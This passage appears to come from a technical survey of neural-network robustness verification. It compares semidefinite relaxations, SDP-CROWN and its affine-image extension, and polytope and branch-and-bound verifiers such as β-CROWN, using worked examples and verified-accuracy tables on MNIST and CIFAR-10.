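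In 2020, this method verified networks about ten times larger than earlier semidefinite methods could. The smaller convolutional architecture had about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and the larger one had 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. The group trained all the networks wholly or partly on PGD attacks, without adding anything to make them easier to verify. The table gives results on 500 test images with ℓ∞ boxes.

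| Network | ε | Attack upper bound | Semidefinite, first-order | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 activations | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 activations | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| The same, trained at 4.4/255 | 2/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

The linear program had no branch and bound, so the last column measures the triangle relaxation and not the best polytope verifier. The semidefinite solver ran for up to 150,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and took up to three hours per instance on one GPU. Training at a larger radius made the last network easier to verify but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 80.3% to 72.0%.

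On the larger CIFAR-10 network, verified accuracy is 31 points below the attack upper bound, compared with 13 points on the smaller one, and the gap widened further in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Either the relaxation or the unfinished optimisation could be responsible. On a fully connected network small enough for an interior-point solver, the first-order bound was on average 0.10 worse than the optimal bound, which was 0.80 away from the attack. The relaxation was thus the main source of error there. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN's pre-activation bounds raised verified accuracy on that network from 83.0% to 91.2%, against an attack upper bound of 93.4%. The exact solver needs too much memory to compute the optimal bound for the convolutional networks, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

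The method also handles quadratic properties, which linear programs must first approximate. Dathathri and colleagues applied it to the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. They checked whether small changes to the code keep the squared error of the image below a threshold. The method verified half of the test cases at a radius about 50 times larger than interval arithmetic could manage, and took up to seven hours per case.

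### Storing a thin factor

Chiu and Zhang applied the Burer–Monteiro factorisation YYᵀ to the basic program before (DNN)² used it on a tighter one. With one column in Y, the problem is the original one of finding the worst real input. Each further column enlarges the feasible set, until at n + 1 columns it is the full semidefinite program. The method works in a loop:

1. A PGD attack supplies the starting values for one column, and small random numbers fill the others. A standard nonlinear solver finds a local minimum and returns its multipliers.
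2. The program computes S and its smallest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is close enough to zero, the correction formula gives a certified bound.
3. Otherwise, the program adds a column to Y and moves a short distance along the eigenvector. This lowers the objective, so the solver can leave the local minimum and continue.

The multipliers are unique under the mild condition that no neuron's input has an average or a spread of exactly zero. A failed check then always gives a direction of improvement. Chiu and Zhang compare this condition to the usual assumption that training does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU.

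A low-rank factor with at most 10 columns was enough in the experiments. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this factor has about 10,000 variables, compared with 485,000 distinct entries in the full matrix. A guarantee for every problem requires a number of columns proportional to √n, and counterexamples exist just below that threshold.

With few columns, the problem's true minimum can be higher than the semidefinite program's value and would then be a better bound. The verifier cannot use it, because the problem over the multipliers is the same for any number of columns. A certified bound therefore never exceeds the one from the full program.

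For networks of this size, the table shows the number of images verified out of 1,000 and the average time per image on a laptop.

| Training and region | Survived PGD | Factorised, with layer bounds | Factorised, without | Best single-neuron linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD attacks, ℓ2, radius 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Ordinary, ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 732 | 696 (127 s) | 534 (27 s) | 232 (16 s) |
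| On PGD attacks, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 760 (124 s) | 314 (16 s) |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 775 | 729 (143 s) | 617 (107 s) | 278 (4 s) |

The paper describes the factorised method as 5 to 10 times slower than the linear program. That fits most of the ℓ2 results, but on the ordinary network with an ℓ∞ box the method is about 36 times slower.

The factorisation reduces memory use more than running time. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues later described its running time as roughly cubic. In their tests, the version with layer bounds took 0.3 hours per image on a small fully connected network and was too slow to evaluate on any of the eight convolutional networks.

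### When the feasible set has no interior

Interior-point solvers can also fail on programs that fit easily in memory. This happens when no feasible matrix has only positive eigenvalues, so the program lacks a property called strict feasibility. The feasible set is then flat in some direction, and the solver has no interior to move through.

If a neuron is always off, its output z must be 0, and the program contains the equation z² = 0. To prove z ≥ −δ from this equation, we need a multiplier w for which z + δ + wz² is never negative. The smallest such w is 1/(4δ), which is 250,000 for δ = 10⁻⁶, and no finite w proves z ≥ 0. The certified bound can therefore approach the true value only if the multiplier grows without limit, and the solver loses accuracy as it grows.

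Ueda and colleagues measured how much interior the 2018 program's feasible set has. For each problem, they searched for the feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible, using 512-bit arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. The networks had 20 neurons per layer, and the MNIST images were shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrices they found averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers, 8 × 10⁻⁸ with six and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and was numerically zero from ten layers on.

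The paper's explanation for the trend is only partly convincing. The smallest eigenvalue of a PSD matrix is at most its smallest diagonal entry, so a single neuron whose entry is forced to zero removes the interior, and deeper networks contain more neurons. The paper argues that no preprocessing can find every always-off neuron. But a neuron that preprocessing misses has a positive computed upper bound u, which limits its diagonal entry to u² without forcing it to zero, so the interior shrinks but does not disappear. The paper also proves a limit on the smallest eigenvalue that depends on the size of each neuron's incoming weights. This limit usually loosens with depth, so it cannot explain the decline.

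The group then tested five changes to the program on full-size MNIST images, with 50 problems per depth. A run counted as solved if the program's value and the multiplier bound agreed to within 10⁻⁶.

| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 program | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaky ReLU in place of ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
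| Rescaled matrix or rescaled weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU equations relaxed by 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| No hidden-layer bounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Rescaling the weights barely helped, even though it removes the very small rows that the theorem identifies as the problem. Relaxing the ReLU equations helped the solver but noticeably loosened the bounds. Removing the hidden-layer bounds worked best.

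Chiu and Zhang's results count against this remedy. On networks with 100 neurons per layer, their semidefinite program without hidden-layer bounds became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the linear program. With the bounds, it stayed much tighter than the linear program at every depth. So at the depths where removing the bounds makes the solver work again, the relaxation may be too loose to be useful.

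Loss of strict feasibility also doesn't fully explain the failures. In the high-precision test, the program without hidden-layer bounds had no measurable interior at 12 layers either, but the ordinary solver still solved every 12-layer problem. The two experiments used different image sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ueda and colleagues also ran one problem on each of four networks from earlier papers, including three two-layer networks that Chiu and Zhang had verified. The smallest eigenvalue was close to zero in all four, but a solver with ordinary precision cannot distinguish a tiny interior from no interior. In a failed run, the solver could not confirm that it had reached the optimum, but the problem may still have a certificate. The solver's last multipliers give a valid bound through the eigenvalue correction once any negative weights on inequalities are set to zero. Ueda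 and colleagues counted such runs as failures because they were studying the solver, but a verifier only needs the corrected bound to be positive.

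## Can an ellipsoid constraint be built into fast bound propagation?

Bound propagation handles much larger networks than semidefinite solvers do, but it relaxes each ReLU separately. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) changes only the constant term of α-CROWN's linear bound at each layer. It computes this constant from a single constraint that the values of all the layer's neurons together lie in a ball or an ellipsoid.

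The method is designed for ℓ2-ball input regions, where ordinary bound propagation performs poorly. These regions can represent realistic changes to an image as well as pixel noise, because a generative network can map a small ball of latent codes to a set of such changes.

### The box around the ball

Bound propagation uses the input region in two steps. The last step minimises a linear function of the input over the region, which *Fast and Complete* does exactly for a ball. The earlier step chooses an upper and a lower line for each ReLU using only the neuron's interval. These lines must hold on the whole box formed by the neurons' intervals, although the verifier needs the bound only on the part of the box that the input ball can reach.

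Suppose the values entering a layer of n neurons fill a ball of radius r. The smallest box around the ball has half-width r, and its corners are r√n from the centre. With 100 neurons, the corners are ten times as far from the centre as the farthest values the layer can receive.

The loss arises because the verifier builds its linear bounds for a larger region than it needs, not because the bounds are linear. For any region, a constant function equal to the true minimum is a valid linear lower bound, and it is exact.

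Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc. Its true minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.414, at x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.707. Bound propagation gives each neuron the interval [−1, 1] and the upper line x/2 + 1/2, so the linear bound is

−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1.

This plane touches the function at all four corners of the box, which lie outside the disc. Its minimum over the disc is −1.707. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and raises the constant from −1 to −0.707. The new plane touches the function at the four points of the circle where both coordinates are ±0.707, and its minimum over the disc is −1.414, which is the function's true minimum there.

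The difference grows with the number of neurons. For n neurons, the constant is −n/2 with the box and −√n/2 with the ball, a ratio of √n. The slopes contribute another −√n/2 to each bound, so the final bound improves by a smaller factor, (√n + 1)/2. For 100 neurons, the bound rises from −55 with the box to −10 with the ball.

For the toy network with inputs in the unit disc, the same calculation gives the exact margin of 0.5, as the full semidefinite program did.

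### From a small semidefinite program to a formula

Suppose the vector y of values entering a layer lies in a ball with centre ŷ and radius r. At this layer, the backward pass bounds a weighted sum c·ReLU(y) from below by a linear function g·y + h. The slopes g come from α-CROWN. The best constant h is the minimum of c·ReLU(y) − g·y over the ball, which Chiu and colleagues bound in four steps.

1. **Split.** Write each value in the split form, y = p − q. Since pq = 0, the neuron contributes (c − g)p + gq to the objective, and its square is p² + q². The ball constraint becomes Σ(p² + q²) − 2ŷ·(p − q) ≤ r² − ‖ŷ‖².
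2. **Lift.** Give each neuron its own 3×3 PSD matrix, with P and Q in place of p² and q². This leaves out all products of different neurons. The neurons are linked only through the ball constraint, which limits the sum of all the P and Q.
3. **Halve the matrices.** Because the entry for pq is zero, the 3×3 matrix is PSD exactly when some share s between 0 and 1 satisfies sP ≥ p² and (1 − s)Q ≥ q². The share s is the fraction of the mixture in which the neuron is on.
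4. **Take the dual.** Attach a weight λ/2 to the ball constraint. The neurons then separate, and each one contributes ap + bq + (λ/2)(P + Q), where a = c − g − λŷ and b = g + λŷ.

For a fixed share s, the smallest value of this term is −[s·min(a, 0)² + (1 − s)·min(b, 0)²]/(2λ). This expression is linear in s, so the minimum over s is at 0 or 1. With φ = min(a, b, 0) for each neuron, adding everything up gives

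h(g, λ) = −½[λ(r² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

Every positive λ gives a valid constant, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient steps together with the slopes and stop at any point. This formula adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has about n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

The optimal share is always 0 or 1, so for a fixed λ the relaxed neurons reach no lower value than real ones. The remaining error arises because the relaxation applies the ball constraint only to the average of a mixture, not to each of its parts.

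### When the formula is exact

If the ball's centre is zero, φ no longer depends on λ. The best λ is ‖φ‖/r, and the constant becomes −r‖φ‖. This is the true minimum for any choice of slopes. Each neuron can lower the objective by at most |φᵢ| per unit of |yᵢ|, when yᵢ has the worse sign, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total decrease to r‖φ‖.

With α-CROWN's slopes, the box gives a constant of −r·Σ|φᵢ|. This sum is at most √n times the Euclidean norm of φ, so the ball can improve the constant by at most a factor of √n. The improvement is that large only if |φᵢ| is the same for every neuron, and there is almost no improvement if one neuron's |φᵢ| is much larger than the rest.

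The theorem covers one layer and a centre at zero. Away from zero, the formula can be worse than the triangle. For one neuron with the interval [−1, 3], the triangle's upper side is 0.75y + 0.75, while the formula gives a constant of 0.875 for the same slope. The formula's line is tangent to the curved upper edge of the semidefinite set for one neuron, and that edge lies above the triangle. In an appendix, Chiu and colleagues add the triangle's upper side to the small program, using one more weight per neuron, and the resulting constant is never worse than the one from the box.

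### Passing the ball through the network

Each hidden layer needs its own ball, centred on the values that the unperturbed input produces there. The radius is the input radius times the spectral norms ‖W‖ of all the weight matrices up to that layer, because a ReLU never moves two points farther apart. The 2025 paper writes the centre as the product of the weight matrices and the input. This leaves out the ReLUs, so the ball is valid only if the unperturbed input switches off no earlier neuron.

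The paper's example is a three-layer network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the unit disc around (1, 1). Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −√2, the true minimum. The example overstates SDP-CROWN's advantage because the −2 comes from interval arithmetic. CROWN also gives −√2 if it computes the hidden intervals by its own backward pass.

A ball fits poorly when a weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. The paper illustrates this with a layer whose weight rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), which maps the unit disc to a tilted ellipse of area 3.14. The ball from the spectral norm has area 8.2. The appendix therefore extends the formula to ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and the one the method chooses here has area 5.1. The neurons' intervals form a box of area 4.5, and the intersection of this box with the axis-parallel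 ellipse has area 4.3.

For this layer, the true minimum of −ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂) is −2. With the slopes fixed at −1/2, the box and the ball both give a lower bound of −2.144, and the axis-parallel ellipse gives −2.042.

### Nine retrained networks

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine networks, using ℓ2 balls around the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. To keep the product of each network's spectral norms close to 1, they first trained the network normally, then trained a new copy to imitate its outputs while keeping the norms small.

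The table gives verified accuracy in percent. The radius is 1.0 for the fully connected network, 0.3 for the other MNIST networks, 8/255 for the largest CIFAR-10 network and 24/255 for the rest. β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, and BICCOS also adds cutting planes. β-CROWN and BICCOS had 300 seconds per problem. "Norm product" is the simplest Lipschitz certificate, which multiplies the spectral norms. The LipSDP column shows the best result among the versions that finished. The full semidefinite program is the factorised method of Chiu and Zhang. A dash means the method took too long.

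| Network | Attack upper bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Norm product | LipSDP | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 36 | 38 | 29 | 30.5 | 53 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 84.5 | 81.5 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 77.5 | 78.5 | – |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 55.5 | 49 | 7.5 | 20 | 20 | 39 | 39 | – |
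| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 38.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 52.5 | 43.5 | 6 | 17.5 | 18 | 33 | 33.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 50.5 | 46 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5 | 63.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 47.5 | – | – |

On the eight convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN came within 3 to 10 points of the attack upper bound. On the largest network, which has 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million parameters, it took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN and 289 for β-CROWN. Across the nine networks, it took at most about three times as long as α-CROWN.

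Branching did little to make up for the looseness of the box constraint. On the largest network, running β-CROWN for five minutes per problem raised verified accuracy from 2.5% to 5%. A large ball leaves many neurons unstable, and branching on a few of them leaves the linear bounds on the rest loose.

The fully connected network is the exception, with the full semidefinite program verifying 53% and SDP-CROWN only 32.5%, fewer than the two branching methods. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image and the full program about 18 minutes. The best single-neuron linear program, with the exact ball as its input region, verified 9%. The paper describes SDP-CROWN's bounds as close to those of full semidefinite methods, but on this network, the only one where the full program finished, their verified percentages differ by about 20 points.

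The 53% figure is in doubt because the 2026 follow-up reports an attack upper bound of 50.5% for the same network and radius, and no sound verifier can exceed that bound on the same images. The gap is five images out of 200, and the attack, the solver's tolerances or the choice of images could explain it.

In a separate test, the group averaged the constants over all layers and 90 margins on three of the networks. SDP-CROWN's constants were better than α-CROWN's at every radius. On the two convolutional networks, α-CROWN's constants dropped steeply as the radius grew, but SDP-CROWN's did not.

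### What the retraining did

The retraining makes these networks unusually easy for any method based on Euclidean distance. The norm product takes about a second for a whole network, yet it verified more images than β-CROWN and BICCOS on eight of the nine networks. SDP-CROWN leads α-CROWN by 18 to 82 points but leads the norm product by only 2.5 to 16.5, and the second gap is a better measure of what the new constant adds on such networks.

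The retraining also lowered ordinary accuracy. The retrained MNIST ConvSmall network classifies 87.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for a normally trained network with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the retrained CNN-A network gets 62%, compared with 80.5% for a normally trained one.

The product of the norms is much larger in normally trained networks. For MNIST ConvSmall, it is 1,132 in the normally trained network and 1.14 in the retrained one. In the normally trained network, an input ball of radius 0.15 becomes an output ball of radius about 170. This ball excludes almost nothing that the intervals allow, so the formula cannot improve on the box in the later layers.

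### Two sources of looseness

The 2026 follow-up by Chiu and colleagues introduces affine-image SDP-CROWN, which is meant for ordinary networks. They divide the error of a bound-propagation method into geometric loss, which occurs when the set enclosing a layer's possible values is too large, and functional loss, which occurs when the linear bound is not the best one for that set.

α-CROWN has no functional loss, because its lines are the best possible for a box, but its geometric loss is large. The 2025 method encloses the values in the intersection of a box and an axis-parallel ellipsoid. When the weights turn the ellipsoid, the method has to wrap the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-parallel one. After rescaling the axes, the wrapping can be too wide by the condition number of the weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. For the example with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5,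 −0.5), this factor is 1.6. In real layers it can be far larger.

The functional loss of the 2025 method comes from reusing α-CROWN's slopes, which suit a box. Consider −ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂) again, on the disc of radius 1 around (0.8, 0.8), where the true minimum is −3.014. Both intervals are [−0.2, 1.8], so α-CROWN uses the slope −0.9 and gets −3.073. With the same slope, the ball formula gives −3.143, which is a looser bound. Optimising the slope moves it to −0.765, where the ball formula gives the exact minimum. The 2026 method therefore treats every slope as a free variable.

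### Keeping the tilt

The new method removes a layer's geometric loss by keeping the equation y = Wx + b and using the ellipsoid that contains x. In the first layer, x is the input and the description is exact. In later layers, the only geometric loss is the loss already present in the previous layer's enclosure.

The derivation extends the one above, with a separate weight λⱼ for each neuron. For any positive λⱼ, the split form gives

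cⱼReLU(yⱼ) − gⱼyⱼ ≥ −(λⱼ/2)(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + λⱼŷⱼ²/2 − φⱼ²/(2λⱼ).

The right side is a downward parabola in yⱼ. When we add up the neurons, the shape of the region affects only the sum of λⱼ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)². For an input ball of radius ε, the largest value of this sum is ε² times the largest eigenvalue of WᵀΛW, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λⱼ. The constant is therefore

h = −½[ε²σ + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼŷⱼ²)]

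for any σ that is at least this eigenvalue.

The 2025 method in effect sets σ to ‖W‖² times the largest λⱼ, as if W stretched every direction equally. In the example with the tilted ellipse, the weights λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/3 make WᵀΛW diagonal, with entries 1 and 1/3. Then σ = 1, the constant is −1, and the final bound is exactly −2, compared with −2.042 for the axis-parallel ellipse.

The full theorem also includes the neurons' intervals and the axis-parallel ellipsoid, with additional weights. The 2025 method added one parameter per layer, whereas the number of parameters is now proportional to the number of neurons. That is still far fewer than the n² parameters of a full program.

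### A test based on row sums

The condition on σ requires σI − WᵀΛW to be positive semidefinite (PSD). This matrix has one row per input and changes whenever the optimiser changes a weight. Computing the largest eigenvalue of WᵀΛW at every step would require much of the computation that bound propagation avoids.

Chiu and colleagues replace the largest eigenvalue with an upper bound from Gershgorin's theorem. For a symmetric matrix M, this bound is the largest value of Mᵢᵢ + Σ|Mᵢⱼ| over the rows i, where the sum runs over the columns j ≠ i. The bound stays valid if each |Mᵢⱼ| is multiplied by lⱼ/lᵢ for any positive numbers l, and the method optimises these scaling factors too.

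For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the largest row sum is 5 and the largest eigenvalue is 4.303. The best scaling makes the two row sums equal, and the bound then matches the eigenvalue exactly. The bound can be looser for matrices with negative entries. If a 3×3 matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −0.4 everywhere else, its largest eigenvalue is 1.4, but no scaling gets the row-sum test below 1.8, because the test ignores signs.

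The test suits convolutional layers because WᵀΛW is sparse. The entry for two input pixels can be nonzero only if some convolution window covers both. For a 4×4 kernel on an MNIST image, each of the 784 rows has at most 49 nonzero entries, and the largest tend to lie near the diagonal. The implementation computes only the nonzero entries, in parallel on a GPU.

In the experiments, the group used the affine image only for the first layer of each ordinary network. For the retrained networks, it kept the ball computed from the spectral norms, which was already nearly tight.

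### Branch and bound on top

The new bound is still computed by a backward pass, so it can replace the bounding step in α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. Each split on the sign of a neuron adds a multiplier, β. Each new case starts from its parent's multipliers and needs only a few gradient steps.

The affine-image term takes the most computation. The method fixes the weights λ and the scaling l at the values it found before any splitting, so it computes this term only once. The bound stays valid, but the weights may no longer be optimal once splitting fixes the signs of some neurons.

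### Results on ordinary networks

The table shows verified accuracy in percent for five networks without norm regularisation. The norm product verified no images for any of them. Each branching method had 150 seconds per problem. The 2025 version of SDP-CROWN includes the interval constraints from its appendix.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
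|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

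On CNN-A-Adv, the 2025 method verified 9% of the images, fewer than β-CROWN. The new method verified 39.5% without branching and 49% with it. On all five networks, the new method without branching verified more images than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with branching. The group did not run the 2025 bound inside branch and bound, so the last column is best compared with β-CROWN and BICCOS.

The remaining gap to the attack is 2 points on the MNIST network trained on attacks and 11 to 14.5 points on the other four. The table has no results for a full semidefinite program, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the row-sum test and how much from the loose enclosures in later layers.

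The new method was slower per bound on the CIFAR-10 networks. On CNN-A-Adv, it took 25 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for α-CROWN and 8 for the 2025 method. With branching it took 49 seconds, while β-CROWN took 122 because most of its runs hit the time limit. On the MNIST network trained on attacks, the new method took 4.4 seconds without branching, while the 2025 method took 7.8.

On the nine retrained networks, the new method verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more than the 2025 method. The largest gain was on the fully connected MNIST network, from 32.5% to 44%. Without branching, the new method was faster than the 2025 method on eight of the nine networks, and the time on the largest network fell from 39 to 8 seconds. With branching, it came within two percentage points of the attack upper bound on all nine, and took 14 seconds on the largest network.

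### Which change matters?

To separate the effects of the changes, Chiu and colleagues plotted certified margins against the radius for five versions of the method. They averaged over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. On the ordinary networks, each change tightened the bound, in this order:

1. α-CROWN, with its box-based constants
2. the 2025 method, which changes only the constants
3. the 2025 method with free slopes
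4. the affine image, with all scaling factors l fixed at 1
5. the affine image, with the scaling factors optimised

The differences grew with the radius. On the retrained networks, the last three versions gave almost the same bounds, so free slopes account for nearly all of the gain there. The tilt of the ellipsoids matters only when the weights stretch space unevenly. The plots show average margins, not the number of verified images, so they can't be used to determine how many of the 30 extra points on CNN-A-Adv come from the slopes and how many from the affine image.

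The method supports only ReLU networks and describes each layer's values through that layer's weight matrix alone. The group leaves tighter enclosures that combine several layers for later work.

### Box inputs

The 2026 paper's appendix extends the theorem to input regions defined by any ℓp norm, including the ℓ∞ box. For a ball, the constant contains the largest scaled row sum, because the whole perturbation could be in one input. For a box, every input can reach its limit at the same time, so the constant contains the sum of all the rows.

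On the toy network with its original box, WᵀW is diagonal, so the row-sum test is exact. With slopes of −1/2, the constant is −1.414 and the slope term is at least −1. The certified margin is 2.5 − 2.414 ≈ 0.086, which matches the full semidefinite program, while CROWN gave −0.5. A single backward pass with one shared weight λ therefore proves this network robust without branching.

The appendix contains only the theorem, and the group reports no experiments with ℓ∞ boxes. Larger networks may gain less than the toy network, because α-CROWN's lines are already designed for a box around the input.

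## When do curved relaxations beat the strongest polytope methods?

Comparisons with the triangle relaxation overstate the advantage of semidefinite programs over polytope methods, because the best polytope verifiers no longer rely on triangles alone. They also use inequalities over several inputs or several neurons, and they split a problem into hundreds of thousands of cases on a GPU. On ℓ2 balls, SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid constraint still beat these verifiers. On ℓ∞ boxes, which approach does better depends mainly on the size of the network.

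### One neuron with many inputs

The single-neuron barrier applies to methods that use only the interval of the value y entering a ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) also uses the limits on each input to the neuron, as the joint set for the sigmoid does. For a ReLU, the joint set has flat sides, each given by a linear constraint, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A verifier therefore adds only the constraints that its current solution violates, which it can find quickly.

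In the toy network, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper side is z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. The joint set replaces it with two tighter sides, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, whose average is the triangle's side. For the second neuron, the corresponding sides are z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. The certified margin is then exactly 0.5, compared with −0.5 for the triangles and 0.086 for the plain semidefinite program, so these linear inequalities give a tighter bound than the curved set on this network.

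### Small groups of neurons

A polytope can also cover the inputs and outputs of several neurons at once. The methods kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2021) compute such polytopes for many small groups in each layer.

This helps only if the verifier has more information about the group's inputs than their separate intervals. If y₁ and y₂ could take any pair of values in the square [−2, 2]², the smallest convex set for the pair would be the product of the two triangles, and the outputs could add up to 4. In the toy network, the inputs also satisfy |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, so the smallest convex set for the pair satisfies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact bound.

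Computing these polytopes for every neuron takes a lot of time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it for only a few. They choose neurons for a joint inequality using branch-and-bound rules that normally choose which neuron to split by looking for loose relaxations. They then tighten the neurons' intervals with the new inequalities and repeat. On fully connected MNIST networks, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more queries in 17% less time. The baselines were other settings of Marabou, so the test does not compare the method with GPU verifiers.

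### Branching on a GPU

When a verifier splits on the sign of a neuron's input, each case gains an inequality such as y ≥ 0. CROWN can make that neuron linear, but it cannot use the inequality to restrict the other neurons. In β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues attach a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split inequality and add it during the backward pass. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β together with the slopes α. With the best α and β, the bound equals that of the triangle linear program with the split inequalities if both use the same pre-activation bounds. β-CROWN can also tune those bounds, and can then beat the linear program. If a case's inequalities contradict each other, the bound grows without limit and the verifier can discard the case.

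Speed matters more than the tightness of each bound. On a standard set of 100 CIFAR-10 problems, an older verifier that solves linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per problem in an average of 2,368 seconds. β-CROWN examined 208,000 cases in 118 seconds. A GPU verifier based on the tighter sets of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues needed 12,000 cases but took 382 seconds. With the same branching rule, β-CROWN examined 510,000 cases in 226 seconds. The times for the other verifiers come from their authors, so the hardware may differ.

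The table shows verified accuracy in percent on 1,000 images for four ReLU networks with ℓ∞ boxes.

| Network | CROWN | Many-input sets | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five hidden layers of 100 | 16.0 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, eight hidden layers of 100 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
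| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |

β-CROWN relaxes each neuron separately within a case, so the barrier applies to every case it examines. It overcomes the barrier by splitting.

An exact solver needs to split only the ReLUs that lower the margin, using a binary variable for each. If a ReLU raises the margin, minimising the margin pushes its output down to max(0, y), which the triangle's lower sides already describe exactly. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) prove in *SART* that skipping these splits halves the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer, but that earlier layers allow no saving in the worst case. They therefore treat each layer in turn as if it were the last, to get tighter pre-activation bounds. Compared with β-CROWN, their verifier reduced the timeout rate by up to 40% and running time by up to two thirds.

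### Cuts and clipping

Cutting planes reduce the number of cases. Let q be 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If q can be anything between 0 and 1, the constraints z ≤ uq and z ≤ y − l(1 − q), together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, describe the triangle. The cuts are linear inequalities over several neurons, which bound propagation can include through additional multipliers. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from an integer-programming solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases it has already proved.

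The toy network shows how a proved case becomes a cut. When both neurons are on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have at least one neuron off, which gives the cut q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. Each neuron satisfies z ≤ 2q, so the cut implies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. The margin is then at least 0.5 in the remaining cases too, so no other case needs a separate proof.

Splits also restrict the input, because linear bounds turn a condition such as y ≥ 0 into a half-space that the input must lie in. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use these half-spaces to tighten the pre-activation bounds, which other verifiers usually compute once and keep. Suppose both inputs lie in [−1, 1], a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and another neuron receives x₁ + 2x₂. Over the whole box, this value can be as low as −3. There are two ways to improve the bound:

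- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the box. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0, and over the smaller box the lowest value is 0.
- **Complete clipping** keeps the half-space and attaches a multiplier β to it. The bound is then β − |1 − β| − |2 − β|, which has bends at β = 1 and β = 2. Its highest value is 1, at β = 2, and this is the exact minimum.

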